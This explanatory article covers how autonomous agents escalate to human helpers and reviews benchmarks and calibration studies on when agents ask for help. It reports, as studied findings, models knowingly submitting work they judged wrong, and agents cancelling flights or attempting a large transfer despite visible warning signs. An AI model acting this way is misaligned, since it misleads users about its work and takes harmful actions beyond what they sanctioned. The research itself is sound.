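# Three Ways Escalation to Human Helpers Fails in Autonomous Agents

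## What happens when an autonomous agent asks a person for help?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, the voice systems that answer company telephones, and programs that run on a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and edit code or book travel. Every such agent eventually meets a case it cannot settle. Agents are usually designed to escalate such cases, which means handing a question, a decision or the whole task to a person because the agent cannot or should not settle the matter alone. That person, called the helper, may be a worker in a remote operations center, the user who set the task, a manager or a call-center employee.

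Much of the case for deploying agents rests on their being able to ask a person for help. An agent with a helper only has to handle most situations and recognize the rest, which is far easier than handling them all. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) make this argument for vehicles in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*: current driving systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can, so a remote operator fills the gap. But a request for help has several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

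### One request, step by step

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a bakery uses a software agent to book couriers. An order comes in for a birthday cake. It gives the customer's name and postcode but no street address. If all goes well, this happens:

1. The agent detects the problem: the address is missing, and nothing it can look up will supply it.
2. It decides to ask and not to guess.
3. It sends the bakery's owner a message that gives the order and the missing item.
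4. It waits, with no courier on the way yet.
5. The owner's answer arrives.
6. The agent checks the answer, in this case by testing whether the street lies in the postcode on the order.
7. It resumes where it stopped and books the courier.

An empty address field is easy to spot before work begins, but many gaps are not. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) call a gap in the information that prevents correct completion of a task a "blocker", and they stress that blockers often emerge only after the agent starts work. An agent may therefore go through the sequence several times in one job.

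The decision whether to ask is also easy to overlook, because agents make it even when nobody designed them to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent runs a command or sends a reply, it has in effect chosen not to escalate.

An agent can keep working while it waits for a person to reply. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which explains how the company's driverless taxis get help, describes a car that continues to use its own sensors after sending a question. The road may clear in the meantime, and the car resolves the vast majority of such situations without the helper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler option for a software agent on a long task, which is to pause, notify the person by email and resume once approval comes.

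### Where the sequence breaks

The agent may never ask. In the bakery, it finds an address on an order the same customer placed two years ago, treats it as current and books the courier. The cake goes to the customer's old house, and the bakery's owner finds out only when the customer calls. The agent may have failed to notice that the address was missing, or it may have noticed and guessed anyway. These two faults look the same from outside but need different remedies.

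An agent can also do harm while it waits for an answer. Suppose it sends a courier to collect a cake before checking the address, then has to ask the owner, who is at the dentist. The courier waits in a warm van, charging by the hour, and the cake melts even though the agent asked the right question and eventually gets the right answer. The agent needed to wait in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can stay until help arrives at acceptably low risk to people, property and data. For this order, a safe state was easy to find: an unsent booking and a cake in the refrigerator. The agent left it too early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends explicit confirmation before any irreversible action, largely because asking does the least harm while the agent can still do nothing.

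In the remaining case, the agent asks in time and waits safely, but then acts on a wrong answer. The owner confuses two customers with the same surname and types the wrong street. The street isn't in the postcode on the order, so the agent could have caught the mistake, but it books the courier anyway. Checking wouldn't catch every mistake, because the agent asked for information it lacked and can test the answer only against what else it knows. A postcode check would have missed a wrong street in the right postcode.

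An agent that asks about everything may avoid the first of these troubles, but needless requests are errors too, because they use up the helper's time. If the bakery's agent also asks the owner to confirm the cake's size, which is on the order, and the courier company, which never changes, the owner might as well book the couriers by hand. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that an agent that always escalates saves no human work, and Trinh and colleagues make the same point about an agent that asks fifty questions per task. Asking too often can also make the helper less careful. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing warnings from human-factors research that large numbers of confirmation prompts produce alarm fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because most of them do not matter. An owner who has tapped "yes" ten times without reading will probably do the same when a question does matter,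 so over-asking can itself lead to wrong answers. A sensible rule for asking has to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the demand on the helper's attention.

### Three settings

Driverless vehicles have the most developed arrangements for getting help from people. Their helpers mostly give remote assistance, which means providing information or advice from a distance while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Usually the vehicle asks a question and the helper answers it. In Waymo's example, a car reaches a construction site with an unusual pattern of traffic cones and asks a helper which lane they close. In harder cases, the helper can propose a path, which the car can accept or reject. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance, so emergency braking is not the helper's job.

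Remote driving, unlike remote assistance, means directly controlling a vehicle's steering, braking and acceleration from a distance. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the person's input enters the vehicle's software, which senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if the input goes into sensing or planning, because the vehicle still does the driving, and is driving if it goes straight to the controls. Even turning a steering wheel to indicate that the car should go around an object counts as assistance, as long as the software treats the movement only as information about the object. Companies differ in what they permit. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla wrote to the senator that a worker can take direct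 control as a last resort, but only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then go no faster than 10.

Software agents that run commands, edit files or send messages need a way to reach their user. Anthropic's developer documentation describes two kinds of request that its Claude models make. Claude asks permission before it uses a tool that the user's settings do not already allow, for instance to delete files. The user can approve the command, change it before it runs, or refuse and say why. Claude also asks clarifying questions when a task has several valid approaches. It can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options, and developers can add a box for free text. One gap is that subagents, to which Claude can delegate part of a job, cannot ask the user clarifying questions.

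In an automated call center, the agent is already talking to a customer, and the helper is an employee who can take over. Escalation here usually means a handoff, in which the case is transferred to a person along with the information they need to continue it. Microsoft, which makes software for building such agents, provides for a handoff when the customer asks for an employee, which they can do at any point, or when the agent cannot work out what the customer wants. Twilio, a maker of communications software, suggests also escalating after two failed attempts at the problem, or when there is a billing dispute, a question of account security, or signs of frustration. Twilio's *AI to human handoff* describes a transfer in which the caller stays on the line while the employee receives the context and an AI-written summary. The agent does not normally come back. With Google Cloud's *CX Agent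 Studio handoff*, for example, it stops responding once the customer has escalated. The employee finishes the case, so the agent does not carry out the last steps of the sequence, checking the answer and resuming, and any mistake the employee makes goes directly to the caller.

### How the settings compare

| | Vehicle with remote assistance | Software agent with tools | Automated call center |
|---|---|---|---|
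| How fast can harm occur? | In tenths of a second | As soon as a harmful command runs | Usually over minutes or days |
| Is stopping safe? | Only in a suitable place | Usually, if no action is half finished | It endangers nobody at once, but leaves the caller without help |
| What can the helper see? | Live camera views and a 3D picture of the scene | The agent's question or proposed command, and anything the user looks up | The conversation or a summary of it; the helper can also question the caller |
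| Who pays for the helper's time? | The operating company | The user, in attention | The company that runs the call center |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that danger on the road can arise in tenths of a second. Waymo told the senator in a letter that the average time between a car's request and the advice it receives is "a matter of seconds". A helper who needs seconds cannot prevent a collision that develops in less than one, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car. A software agent can also do sudden damage, such as by deleting the wrong folder, but it chooses when to run the command, so it can ask the user first and wait however long the reply takes.

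Software can often just stop while it waits for an answer. Anthropic's system can hold a request open indefinitely, and a developer can have the program shut down and resume from a saved session when the answer comes. But conditions outside the program can keep changing, as in the example of the cake in the van. Whether a vehicle can wait safely depends on where it stops. A truck standing in a freeway lane is a hazard, and Aurora has its trucks carry out a maneuver such as pulling off the freeway if no specialist responds. Engineers call the stable, stopped state at the end of such a maneuver a minimal risk condition. A caller on hold is rarely in physical danger, but someone reporting a stolen bank card can lose money while they wait.

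The helper's view of the problem limits how good the answer can be. A Waymo worker has live views from the car's exterior cameras and can rewind them, and so may notice what the software misread. The user of a software agent starts from a question and a set of options that the model wrote. If the model has misunderstood the task, every option may be wrong, and the user has to check the files to find out. The call-center employee may get only a summary that another program wrote, but can ask the customer again, which the other helpers often cannot do.

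Human help also costs money. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio works only because the workers do not watch the cars continuously and most cars need no help at any given moment. It also gives the company a reason to keep requests rare and short. A call center has the same reason but a weaker check on it, because a missed handoff saves the company an employee's time while the caller bears much of the harm. The user of a software agent often bears both losses, since they lose time when the agent asks needlessly and work when it fails to ask.

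## Do agents notice when they need help?

Most tests of software agents supply all the information a task requires, so they can't show whether an agent would ask for help when something is missing. An agent that would guess scores the same as one that would ask. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench in April 2026 to distinguish between the two. They took tasks that leading models could already do, removed some of the information or made it unclear, and gave the agent a way to ask for it.

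### A test with missing information

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. The agent changes the code of a large software project in half of them and turns a plain-English question into a database query in the other half. Each task contains three to five blockers, 1,131 in total. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as what counts as "quick" in a question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", a region whose borders people draw differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

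Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching the files or making an obvious guess. For every task, the reference models also had to fail at least 95% of the time when they could not ask questions, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. So when a capable model fails a HiL-Bench task, the most likely reason is that it did not get the information it needed.

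Most blockers come to light only during the work. In a test of this, Claude Opus 4.6 had the descriptions of the database tasks and could ask questions, but had no access to the database. It asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, but a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, handles them instead of a person. It compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Vague questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one.

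### How Ask-F1 works

Two numbers describe how well an agent asks. Recall is the share of blockers that it asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a blocker. Trinh and colleagues combine them in a score named Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In their example, a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each hit a different blocker. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which is too generous to an agent that asks so many unnecessary questions. An agent that found the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

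The formula gives precision and recall equal weight for every task, although failing to ask a needed question may do far more or far less harm than asking an unnecessary one.

### Results in April 2026

The table shows the share of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then with the ask_human tool instead.

| Model | Database: all information | Database: must ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: all information | Coding: must ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
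|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

Every model did much worse when it had to request help, and the coding tasks were harder than the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned a lot about common programming practice, so they fill gaps in code with confident guesses. Gaps in a company's business rules are easier to recognize.

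The pass rates understate how often the models noticed they needed help, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, and that these chances are independent. It will ask about all four in about 14% of attempts, and has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks (its recall) and passed 39% of the tasks.

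### Failing to notice, and noticing without asking

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause, and found that the model families failed differently.

The GPT models rarely noticed that information was missing, so giving them a way to ask for help changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had business notes stating that the production database had no column for economic resilience, but it still matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and wrote its query accordingly.

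Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions than any other model on the database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task, but only 36% of them addressed a blocker. The tool did stop it from stalling. Among the failures that the researchers classified as tool-use failures, the number in which Gemini never made the crucial database call fell from 28 without the tool to three with it. The improvement did not carry over to the coding tasks.

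Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. It also explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) as other models. Trinh and colleagues report that, without the ask_human tool, it knowingly submitted bad work in 45% of the database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, though that is only nine attempts out of 20. With the tool, it still did so in eight out of 20, so the lack of a way to ask cannot explain the behavior.

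*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence that agents notice trouble and carry on. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. The agent should complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask for clarification. In some pairs the problem is visible from the start, and in others the agent can discover it only by using its tools.

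The researchers tested 17 models, which on average handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. Of the failures on problems that emerged during the work, 74% came after a tool had shown the agent the warning sign. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

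Agents were no more cautious when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that called for an action and 61.8% of those that called only for a report. The kind of problem mattered more. Across the pairs, models did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% on average) and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted (28%). An agent discovers that a tool is missing when it needs it, but it can easily read two conflicting records, accept one and continue.

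Some models can tell that they don't know an answer but don't realize that a person could help them find it. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy et al., 2026) tested 22 models that take images as well as text. In one kind of task, blocks hide an object, and the model can name the object, admit that it does not know, or ask the user to move the blocks. Other tasks use blurred photographs, half-finished sketches or a video frame from the wrong moment. The researchers built the tasks from seven existing datasets and discarded images that models could often identify at first sight.

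With clear images, the models got 79.8% right on average. When they had to ask for a better view first, the average fell to 17.5%, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. For objects hidden behind blocks, the average fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, and the three OpenAI models tested, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, identified none of those objects.

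De Min and colleagues also found that a model can request help often without recognizing what help it needs. They replaced the sensible requests on the menu with useless ones, such as an offer to rewind the video when the image was a drawing. Some models that had often asked for help kept choosing these options. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose the useless requests in 49% of cases, compared with 37% for the sensible ones. Its requests came from a tendency to avoid the answer "I do not know" rather than from working out what it needed to see.

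### Can training or instructions make agents ask?

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained the share of blockers it had found. The agent that asked 50 questions, four of which targeted blockers, would earn 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8, or −2.6, which is less than the zero it would earn by asking nothing. If it had asked only five questions, with the same four targeting blockers, it would earn 1.9.

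The trained model had higher recall and precision on tasks it had not seen, and passed more of them. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting what it cannot resolve. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. They tested on only 30 tasks in each domain. Both domains also had the same kinds of blocker and the same simulated helper, so the model may partly have learned how HiL-Bench works.

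A badly chosen reward produces an agent that does little except ask for help. De Min and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward for a valid request for help. When a request was worth 0.75, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, higher than that of any of the 22 untrained models. When a request was worth as much as a correct answer, the model averaged 15.1 requests per task and seldom answered.

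Instructing an agent takes less work than training it, and can have a surprisingly large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., May 2026) tested coding products that people use on HiL-Bench tasks. These products wrap a model in a harness, the software that gives it tools and standing instructions. In its normal configuration, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 3%. Both have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but they seldom used it, in some cases because the harness discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had begun to write code.

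The researchers then added the ask_human tool and firm instructions to use it. Codex rose to 53%, while Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex improved when the researchers told it that it must ask and would otherwise fail, and its questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. Claude Code barely responded to the same order. The original instructions let an agent skip a question if it believed the answer was somewhere in the code. Claude Code did better when the researchers forbade such inferences, but that change alone made no difference for Codex.

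GPT-5.5 was clearly more able to ask for help than it normally showed in Codex. In HiL-Bench's plain research harness, it passed 29% of the tasks, about four times its score in unmodified Codex. A company that wants its agent to ask for help should therefore test the whole product, because a good score for the model is weak evidence of how the product will behave for users. The company also can't assume that an instruction that works in one product will work in another.

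### How fast have scores risen?

In April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best combined score on HiL-Bench's coding and database tasks, at 24%. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first on the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain, with 79.67, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second, with 77.33. The written takeaways on the same page still list Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at 24%, so they clearly predate the ranking.

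The leaderboard's ranked column has no label, and the page describes two measures, pass rate and Ask-F1. The column shows the pass rate, which is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. It lists GPT-5.4 at 9.67 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 4.33, close to their combined pass rates of 9% and 4% in the original paper, where their Ask-F1 scores were 34% and 28%.

Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.33%, although the same model scored 24% before. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 have also gained between 11 and 15 points since the paper. Scale AI gives no reason. Easier tasks should also have raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which hardly changed. Scale AI may have rerun some models under new settings and kept the old results for others, but that is a guess. A fair estimate of progress starts from 38% rather than 24%. The best score has risen by about 41 points in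 eight months, which is still very fast.

An agent can pass 80% of the tasks while missing about one blocker in five in any single attempt, on the same rough assumptions as before of four independent blockers and three attempts per task. The ranking also leaves out precision, so it does not show how many needless questions the top agents ask.

A newer test suggests that the gains depend on what kind of information is missing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and the organization's records, but the records are incomplete or out of date. A simulated staff member, called the operator, knows what has changed and answers questions about specific things, but a general question such as "any other constraints?" gets the agent no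 useful information.

In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records have vehicle 1 returning by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, and that changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without it. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin, meaning that it sounds as important as the first but makes no difference. They included 95 twins in the benchmark to find out whether agents can tell which facts are worth asking about.

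To measure how much a fact matters, they first give every plan a loss. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and in between for a plan that works but costs too much. An agent that has not asked about a fact has to choose one plan without knowing whether the fact holds. For each possible plan, a solver (a program that finds optimal plans) calculates the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it does not, and keeps the worse of the two. The lowest of these worst cases is the fact's regret:

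regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

If the same plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent gains nothing by asking, even when the fact lowers profit. In a candy-blending task, for example, a higher price for glucose syrup cuts the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, and has a regret of 0.093 once the other facts are known.

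All four models that Tang and colleagues tested are also on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, which allows a rough comparison, though the settings may differ between the two tests.

| Model | HiL-Bench tasks passed | Ask2Decide: first plan unworkable | Ask2Decide: questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62% | 58% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61% | 81% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56% | 98% | 0.6 |
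| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 79% | 3.9 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most failures came from not finding things out. Most strikingly, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing in Ask2Decide, even though it passes more than half of the HiL-Bench tasks, which it could hardly do without asking. This is probably because the two tests hide information differently. In HiL-Bench, the agent runs into an undefined term or a contradiction while it works. In Ask2Decide, the records often look complete. A return time of 11:40, for example, doesn't look wrong, so the agent has to think of asking whether anything has changed.

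The models that did ask were not very good at choosing what to ask. Before their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This slight preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on the main set of large problems and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. All four models improved their plans after the operator rejected them, but in real work the first sign of a bad plan may be a vehicle that fails to return on time.

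### What do agents do outside the laboratory?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude asks for clarification in everyday use, drawing on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company that summarized the study, puts the rate on the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Users interrupted Claude in 7.1% of turns on those tasks.

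Claude sometimes stopped for reasons other than missing information. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or other access in 12%.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests, as Anthropic argues, that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Usage records cannot settle whether Claude asks when it should, because they include only the questions it did ask. However, the most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct it, and in some of those cases Claude could presumably have asked first.

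Driverless cars are a higher-stakes example from the field. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such events between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the last three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones three days after Waymo had updated its software to keep cars out of closed lanes.

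Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no injuries or collisions. California barred Waymo from its freeways anyway, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide while it worked on a permanent fix.

News reports on the recall do not mention whether these cars asked a helper about the cones, as the car in Waymo's own example does. A car might have driven in without asking, asked and kept moving while it waited, or asked and received a wrong answer. The omission matters because each of these failures would need a different fix.

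Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after 13 similar events. The Washington Times (2026) lists six in the Phoenix area in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on May 18. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the events to cars either failing to recognize the construction zone or wrongly prioritizing avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that does not recognize a construction zone has no reason to ask for help with it. If the car instead prioritized another hazard, it may have seen the cones and driven past them anyway, much as the software agents carried on after a tool had shown them the problem. If the November events had the same causes, more helpers or faster answers would not have prevented them.

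### What the benchmarks leave out

Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so an agent can do well by assuming that something is always missing. Codex rose to 53% when it was told that it would fail if it did not ask. That warning is accurate for every HiL-Bench task, but much ordinary work can be done without asking.

Suppose an agent asks five questions on every HiL-Bench task, and four of them hit a blocker. Its precision is 80%, which looks excellent. If it still asks five questions per task in an office where only one task in ten has any blockers, it asks 500 questions over 100 tasks, of which 40 are useful. Its precision falls to 8%, as low as that of the agent with 50 questions in the earlier example.

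Liu and colleagues address this problem well by using pairs of tasks. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one task in every pair wrong, so it scores zero. But the test ends when the agent asks for help, so it doesn't measure whether the agent would use an answer well. The researchers also tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of December 2026.

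HiL-Bench does supply answers, but its simulated helper doesn't behave like a typical coworker. Trinh and colleagues found that the language model behind ask_human recognizes 91% of valid questions and dismisses the rest, roughly one in eleven, as irrelevant. If those errors are independent, an agent that asks perfectly about four blockers will have at least one question wrongly dismissed in about three tasks out of ten, and will have to rephrase it. When the helper does answer, the answer is complete, correct and immediate.

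People are less forthcoming than simulated operators. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A simulated operator, a language model with a simple prompt, left the fact out only 7% of the time. Fewer of the agent's first plans were unworkable with human operators than with the simulated one (33% against 48%), but slightly more of its final plans were (8% against 6%). The researchers then built a second simulated operator to imitate the participants, and used it to test the four models.

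Even this more realistic operator almost never states anything false, because a check keeps its replies consistent with the facts. In HiL-Bench, an agent that verifies an answer gains nothing and uses up steps it could have spent on the task. Training with a helper who is always right likewise gives a model no incentive to learn to doubt the helper's answers.

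## How should an agent decide whether to ask?

An agent should ask for help when the expected cost of asking is lower than the expected cost of acting alone.

The comparison depends on only four numbers. The agent is right on its own with probability p, and the helper is right with probability h. A wrong decision causes a loss L, whoever makes it. Asking adds a loss c, which covers the helper's time and any delay.

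If the agent acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it expects to lose (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c for certain and the helper is wrong with probability 1 − h, so it expects to lose c + (1 − h)L. Asking is better when

c + (1 − h)L < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

p < h − c/L

Suppose a cake sent to the wrong address costs the bakery $100, interrupting the owner costs $5, and the owner is right 95% of the time. The threshold is 0.95 − 5/100, or 0.90. An agent that is 80% sure of an address should ask, because it expects to lose $10 by asking and $20 by guessing. An agent that is 97% sure should book the courier, because it expects to lose only $3 by guessing.

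Higher stakes raise the threshold. If a mistake costs $10, the agent should ask only when it is less than 45% sure. If a mistake costs $10,000, the threshold rises to almost 95%. It can't exceed 95% however high the stakes are, because relying on a helper who is less reliable than the agent makes things worse. This assumes that the agent adopts the helper's answer. An agent that can weigh the answer against its own evidence has more to gain from asking.

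### Why the rule depends on calibration

The rule depends on the agent's true chance of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose the bakery's agent estimates its chance at 95% when it is really 70%. Since 95% is above the threshold, it books the courier without asking and expects to lose $5 on average. Although it has applied the rule correctly, it loses an average of $30, three times the $10 it would have lost by asking.

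Underconfidence does less damage here. An agent that is right 97% of the time but puts its chance at 85% will ask, and lose $10 when acting alone would have lost it $3 on average. A wrong estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. For example, an agent that believes 80% when the truth is 60% would ask either way.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold and proves that, when an agent uses it, miscalibration adds a loss of at most L times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the truth. In the bakery that limit is 100 × 0.25, or $25, and the actual extra loss was $20. Shaikh concludes that improving calibration matters more than refining the decision rule. He also simulated failures that look exactly like successes. As their share of all failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to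 85.7%. The rate at which the agent asked for help also fell, from 47% of cases to 37%, because these failures looked safe.

Coding agents have shown overconfidence on this scale. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult software tasks, then had each model review its own finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

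| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so it would hardly ever have asked for help under the bakery's threshold.

A developer can correct this kind of error after the fact. Kaddour and colleagues used a standard statistical adjustment to make GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates match its actual success rate almost perfectly. But a calibrated agent may still not know which tasks need help. If it succeeded on 35% of tasks and put its chance at 35% on every one, it would be perfectly calibrated and would ask every time. The agent also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks it will get right than on those it will get wrong. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly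 chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.58 when it reviewed its finished work.

Doubts during the work were no better as a guide. On 97% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident as it worked, but its confidence fell by about as much on the tasks it solved as on those it failed. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. It reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount, so it gave no new information about which tasks that model would fail.

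Training can improve an agent's estimates directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state after every action how likely its whole attempt was to succeed. Part of the model's reward was

1 − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 70% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it states 70%, but only about 0.73 if it states 95%, so an accurate estimate pays best. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

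The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could sensibly hand over a task at the start, but would be a poor judge of when an attempt had gone wrong. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that a formula using only the number of steps and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did in two of three environments.

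*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a separate calibrator that estimates confidence in place of the agent. The calibrator examines the record of everything the agent did, not just its final output, and works on new kinds of task without retraining.

### Asking now or later

The basic rule compares asking now with acting now, but an agent can often gather more evidence first. Suppose the bakery's agent is 80% sure that an old address is still current. Asking the owner has an expected cost of $10. For $1, though, the agent can look through the customer's recent orders. Say there is a 60% chance that these support the address and raise its confidence to 98%, and a 40% chance that they cast doubt on it and lower its confidence to 53%. The agent would book the courier in the first case, expecting to lose $2, and ask in the second, expecting to lose $10. The whole plan costs

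1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = $6.20

which is less than the cost of asking at once.

Now suppose the agent books the courier first and cannot cancel. If the orders then cast doubt on the address, it is too late to ask, and the expected loss in that case is $47 instead of $10. The plan now costs 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 47, or $21, more than twice as much as asking at once. Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only while the agent can still act on it. An agent should therefore apply the threshold before every action it cannot undo, and early enough for the helper to reply.

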